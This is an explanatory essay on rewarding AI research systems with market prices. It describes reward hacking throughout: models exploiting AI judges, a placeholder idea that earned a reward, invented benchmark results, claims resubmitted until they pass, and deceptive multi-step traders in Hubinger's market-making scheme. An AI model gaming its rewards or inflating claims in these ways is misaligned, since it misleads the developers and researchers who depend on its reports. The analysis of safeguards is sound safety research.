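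*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) used planted errors to test the AI review system of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The system, which could run code and search the web, caught significantly more of the errors than the underlying language model alone. But if a language model invents the errors, it will tend to choose ones it can recognise, and the test will miss the most important blind spots. People should supply some of the errors, ideally from real papers that failed. The sponsor would also have to identify the planted claims after settlement, so that no research system cites them.

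### Settlement by new data

The most reliable remedy is to settle contracts on outside evidence, even if the sponsor can afford to test only a few claims. Prices then depend heavily on how the remaining contracts are settled. Suppose replications settle a random 10% of contracts and a model settles the rest. A contract on a false claim that the model will accept still pays out 90% of the time, so traders who know the claim is false will push the price to about 0.90. To bring that price down to 0.50, the sponsor would have to replicate half of all claims.

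The sponsor could instead refund every trade on an untested claim and raise the payoffs on tested ones, as in Liu and colleagues' decision market. Traders could then profit only from the result of a replication, so the same claim's price should fall towards zero. The AI verdicts can still be useful as published forecasts, as long as nobody is paid for matching them.

New data are easiest to collect in fields where AI systems already do much of their research. A claim that one training method beats another can be tested on fresh datasets with new random starting points, often within days. The sponsor should choose those datasets after trading closes and give the AI system that made the claim no access to the test. Testing a claim about charity donors still requires setting up a collection box and observing donors for several weeks.

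## Market prices as a reward for research-generating AI

An AI research system could propose thousands of claims about charitable giving in a day, far more than anyone could test. Its developer could have AI traders price them all and then use the prices for selection or training. In selection, the developer keeps only the claims with the highest prices. In training, each price becomes a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system to produce more claims like those with high prices. The system then proposes new claims for the traders to price, and the process repeats.

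Market prices are attractive as rewards because training needs many rewards, and AI traders can price a claim in minutes, whereas a replication takes months. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using 76,800 scored answers in each full run. SCORE attempted replications of 164 papers in seven years. At $1 for a light forecast, 76,800 prices would cost about $77,000 in model use.

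However, this loop risks a Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less useful once something is optimised to score well on it. Traders who price ordinary claims accurately may still overprice claims from a system that has learned what raises their estimates.

### Forecasters as rankers and reward models

Wen and colleagues suggested using their forecaster of AI experiments to rank the ideas of automated research systems, or as a reward model, which scores outputs during training. To check whether the forecaster relied on shortcuts, they added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and its accuracy held up. This is reassuring for ranking ordinary ideas, but the test included no ideas from a system trained to get high scores from the forecaster. Mule and colleagues proposed using their small models to shortlist AI-generated ideas before anyone runs an experiment.

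Takagi wants AI forecasters to price the claims from every run of a research agent. He would treat high-priced claims as confirmed without an outside test. He would send low-priced claims that turn out to be true for further study, though someone would still have to find out which ones are true.

Several 2026 systems train idea generators on AI judgements, though none seems to use a market price. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They then trained a second model to propose research ideas, rewarding each idea by the share of rival ideas it beat in the judge's comparisons. By majority vote, three other language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to the original model's for 81.5% of test papers.

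Training with a judge that had not learned from citations still produced a win rate of 73.0%. That judge was right on 58% of citation comparisons, compared with 77% for the judge trained on citations. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on learning which papers succeed. Some of it may reflect a style that language models rate highly, and nobody ran experiments to test whether the ideas worked.

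*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used predicted citations per year as the reward for training a model to generate computer science ideas. The share of ideas that a majority of outside language models judged impactful rose from 31% to 52%. The final share ranged from 20% with GPT-5.1 as the evaluator to 82% with GPT-4.1. One sample idea from the trained model includes a claim of state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, although nobody had built the method. The untrained model's idea for the same research goal included no such claim.

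### Choosing the highest price

Selection can mislead a developer even if the research system has learned nothing about the traders. Suppose the traders' raw signal about each claim is the sum of the claim's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The signal has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest signal among 1,000 claims averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

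Its expected quality is lower. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula. For a quality *x*, an error *z* and a signal *s*, all with a mean of zero,

$$E[x \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

With equal variances, half of the signal is error, so the expected quality of the chosen claim is 2.3.

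Selection still works well in this example, because a quality of 2.3 is far above average. Traders who know how noisy their signal is would halve it before setting a price, so the price would not be inflated. But they can know how noisy it is only if their errors on the AI system's claims resemble their errors on past claims.

Rare, large errors do more harm. Suppose one claim in 1,000, whatever its quality, has a flaw that raises its signal by 10.

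| Claims to choose from | Expected signal of the best, without the flaw | Expected quality, without the flaw | Expected quality, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Among 1,000 claims, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed claim is almost always the one chosen. Choosing from 1,000 claims therefore gives a worse result than choosing from 100.

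A system can also resubmit a claim until it passes. If a false claim has a 20% chance of passing each independent check, its chance of passing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Suppose half of all claims are true, and true claims pass a check 80% of the time. A claim that passes a single check then has an 80% chance of being true. If the system can make ten attempts and reports only a success, a reported claim has a 53% chance of being true.

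Resubmitting a false claim to ten copies of one model raises its chance of passing by less than ten independent checks would, because the copies' judgments are not independent. But a system can also reword the claim, change the sample or try another analysis, and each change gives it another chance. The sponsor should therefore record every attempt. If a false claim needs to pass only one of ten independent checks, each check would have to pass only 2.2% of false claims to keep the overall chance at 20%.

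### How training exploits the traders

Selecting claims by price only filters what the system already produces, while training on price changes what it produces. If a phrase slightly raises prices, the selected claims will contain it somewhat more often than the rest, but a system trained on price might put it in every claim.

Lyu and colleagues studied this process with AI judges of mathematics answers. For each kind of bad answer, they multiplied the rate at which the model produced it before reinforcement learning by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether models would exploit it. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. When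 a rule blocked one flaw, the model exploited another.

The researchers had deliberately taught the model to produce some bad answers, and without this preparation no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare, so an accepted bad answer earned an unusually large advantage. Bold research claims may be similar, since few deserve a high price.

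A system trained to earn high prices could do so without improving its research. It could propose safe claims, such as that people give more to charity when asked. It could also keep the settlement terms vague, since almost any result would support a claim that pictures of eyes "can affect" giving. More persuasive wording might also raise the price, like the invented benchmark results in Kale and colleagues' example.

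Some false results can be replicated. Suppose a payment app counts some donations twice whenever it displays a picture of eyes. A replication that uses the same app will find the same false effect, so traders who expect the contract to pay will be right, even though the picture doesn't make people donate more.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports several such exploits by a model being trained to propose research ideas. An AI judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and rewarded a match. The model produced overlong ideas, vague ideas, and ideas full of irrelevant detail. In one case it wrote a placeholder instead of an idea. The judge supplied its own idea, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the reward.

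Training a forecaster can also lead to reward hacking. Mule and colleagues saw this, along with incomplete reasoning, in their first attempts at reinforcement learning with rewards based on known outcomes. In later attempts, they first fine-tuned the model on examples of good reasoning.

### How much optimisation a reward can bear

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the damage from over-optimisation. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

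When they generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α reflects the initial benefit and β the damage. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, and the damage was smaller when the reward model was trained on more data.

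Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length. In a research market, the equivalent of such an output would be a claim unlike any the traders had seen settled. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because in the quality-plus-error formula expected quality always rises with the signal.

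Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that going from 1,000 to a million comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

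Choosing the best of *n* outputs gives a *K* of roughly ln *n*, so the number of candidates worth considering is, very roughly, at most the number of relevant comparisons. Replication research has supplied only a few hundred outcomes, weak support for picking the best of a million claims. The limit for a real market could be quite different, because AI traders also draw on general knowledge and outcomes are not the same as comparisons.

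### When traders can correct the reward

A market has an advantage over a fixed reward model because people and programs can earn money by correcting wrong prices. Suppose a claim trades at 0.90 but has only a 0.10 chance of replicating. A trader who notices this expects to make 0.80 on each contract sold. The sales lower the price, the research system's reward falls, and further training steers the system away from such claims.

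This works only if contracts settle. If 1% of claims go to replication and the sponsor refunds the other trades, traders earn little by correcting prices, and manipulation is cheap. In an LMSR market with *b* = $100, pushing a false claim from 0.50 to 0.90 costs about $161, but the expected loss is only $1.61. A developer might gladly pay that to advertise a research system whose claims trade at high prices. Scaling up the gains and losses on tested claims, as in Liu and colleagues' decision market, would restore the incentives.

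The correcting traders must also make different errors from the research system, or they will miss the flaws that it missed. They must adapt as quickly as it does, too. Lyu and colleagues updated their model after every 256 answers, up to 300 times in a run. A trader that learns only from replications might wait a year for its first result, and by then the system could have finished many training runs.

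Traders that re-run code or inspect raw data can respond much faster, and anyone with a new way of finding errors can enter an open market immediately. This could make a market harder to exploit than a single AI judge. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI traders can keep up with a research system that trains against their prices.

### Rewarding a model for moving the price

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes rewarding a model for changing a price rather than for earning a high one. One model, the market maker, sets the price by predicting what a person will believe about a question after hearing the arguments. A second model, the trader, writes an argument to change that prediction. They take turns until the prediction stops moving. Training rewards the market maker for predicting the person's final belief and the trader for the size of each shift. After training,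 the developer discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions.

Suppose the market maker puts the original charity claim at 0.80. The trader points out that the analysis counted some donors twice, and the market maker lowers its prediction to 0.15, which earns the trader a reward of 0.65. If the market maker had anticipated this objection, it would have started at 0.15 and the trader would have earned nothing by raising it. The trader therefore has an incentive to reveal the double counting, whereas a research system rewarded for high prices would have an incentive to conceal it.

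The scheme works only if the trader tries to maximise only the reward for its next argument. If it planned ahead, it could use a misleading argument to push the prediction to 0.95 and then reveal the double counting, for a total reward of 0.15 + 0.80 = 0.95. Hubinger would therefore use the market maker to help people check that neither model plans across several steps. He would also let the trader question saved copies of itself from earlier turns, so that it could earn a reward by exposing an earlier lie.

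In this scheme, a person's final belief settles the question. Settlement is fast because it needs no new data, but Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may convince people more than true ones. A commenter on the post added that the market maker would at best predict what a person thinks after a limited number of arguments, and that the trader would choose the most persuasive arguments rather than the most relevant.

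*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu et al., 2025) tested a simplified version with 16 language models on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both roles, for up to ten rounds. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models. For the OpenAI and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5, depending on the questions. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them on the rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the incentives work. They left deceptive traders for later research.

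### Safeguards for the training loop

No one seems to have published tests of safeguards on a research system trained with market prices. The closest evidence comes from AI judges and learned reward models.

A sponsor could correct the prices with random audits. It would replicate a randomly chosen share *a* of the claims after trading closes. If *p* is the price and *o* the outcome, coded 1 or 0, an audited claim would earn the reward

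$$p + \frac{o-p}{a},$$

and every other claim would earn *p*. The average reward then equals the outcome, whatever the price. With 10% audits, a false claim priced at 0.90 earns 0.90 nine times out of ten and −8.1 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Inflating prices therefore gains the research system nothing on average.

The drawback is that audits add noise. If prices have a Brier score of 0.20, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 at a 10% audit rate and 4.5 at a 1% rate, which is large for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. Auditing 10% of 76,800 claims would take 7,680 replications, which is impossible for charity experiments but might be practical for AI experiments that take minutes. Audits would also miss any error that the replication shares, such as the faulty payment app.

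The developer can also keep some traders' prices out of training and check whether they diverge from the prices used in it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used a similar check on a research agent that built tests for other AI agents. The process favoured tests on which certain AI solvers did badly, so the agent could have succeeded by targeting those solvers' weaknesses. To detect this, the researchers also ran solvers whose results the agent never saw.

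A more basic problem was that the agent built a far too easy test when it worked without human guidance. Claude Opus 5, an outside solver, scored 98 out of 100 on that test, compared with 66 on the one the agent built when people told it in detail what to build and supplied the sources. Only one run was fully unguided, so the size of the difference is uncertain. AI judges caught some bad tests, including one that leaked its answers, but they used the same model as the agent and may have missed errors they shared with it.

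Outside traders have the same weakness. In the earlier selection example, the best of 1,000 claims had an expected signal of 4.6, of which 2.3 was error. An outside trader's expected signal for that claim is 3.9 if its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with those of the traders in the loop, and 3.2 if the correlation is 0.4. Comparing the two signals would reveal only 30% of the inflation in the first case and 60% in the second. If the developer keeps using the outside trader's prices to choose between versions of the system, that trader also gradually becomes part of the loop.

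Another option is to retrain the traders on exposed failures. Salimi and colleagues collected 177 ideas from their training runs, had experts label them, and revised the AI judge. Its precision, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, rose from 0.85 to 1.00. They used the same 177 ideas to compare judge designs, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the judge would handle new exploits. Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest that fixing one flaw may shift exploitation to the next. An untested calculation by Gao and colleagues implies that repeatedly retraining the reward model should reduce over-optimisation but would not stop selection from favouring ordinary noise.

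None of these measures stops a system from proposing claims that are true and trivial. To discourage that, the sponsor could reward informativeness as well as truth. Let *p*₀ be the price before the traders see the system's evidence and *p*₁ the price afterwards. Once the claim settles, the system earns

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{if it holds, and}\quad \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{if it fails.}$$

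An LMSR trader who moved the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ would make the same profit, multiplied by *b*.

| Claim | Price before → after | True probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial and almost certainly true | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Uncertain, with good evidence | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Uncertain, with persuasive but worthless evidence | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.22 |

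This rule seems to be untested for research systems. It needs settled outcomes, because paying for price movement alone would again reward persuasion. A claim can also be informative but useless, such as a claim that the first coin in a collection box was minted in an even year. People would still have to choose the questions, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that detailed human direction helps.

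Limiting optimisation has the most experimental support, though only with reward models standing in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues penalised the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. At any given distance from that behaviour, the penalty did not improve the true score, so it worked much like stopping training early. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the price itself keeps rising. Audits or outside traders could show when to stop, and Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests stopping sooner when the traders have learned from few outcomes. For claims that take a year to settle, a developer would be safer using prices only to decide which of a few dozen claims to replicate first.
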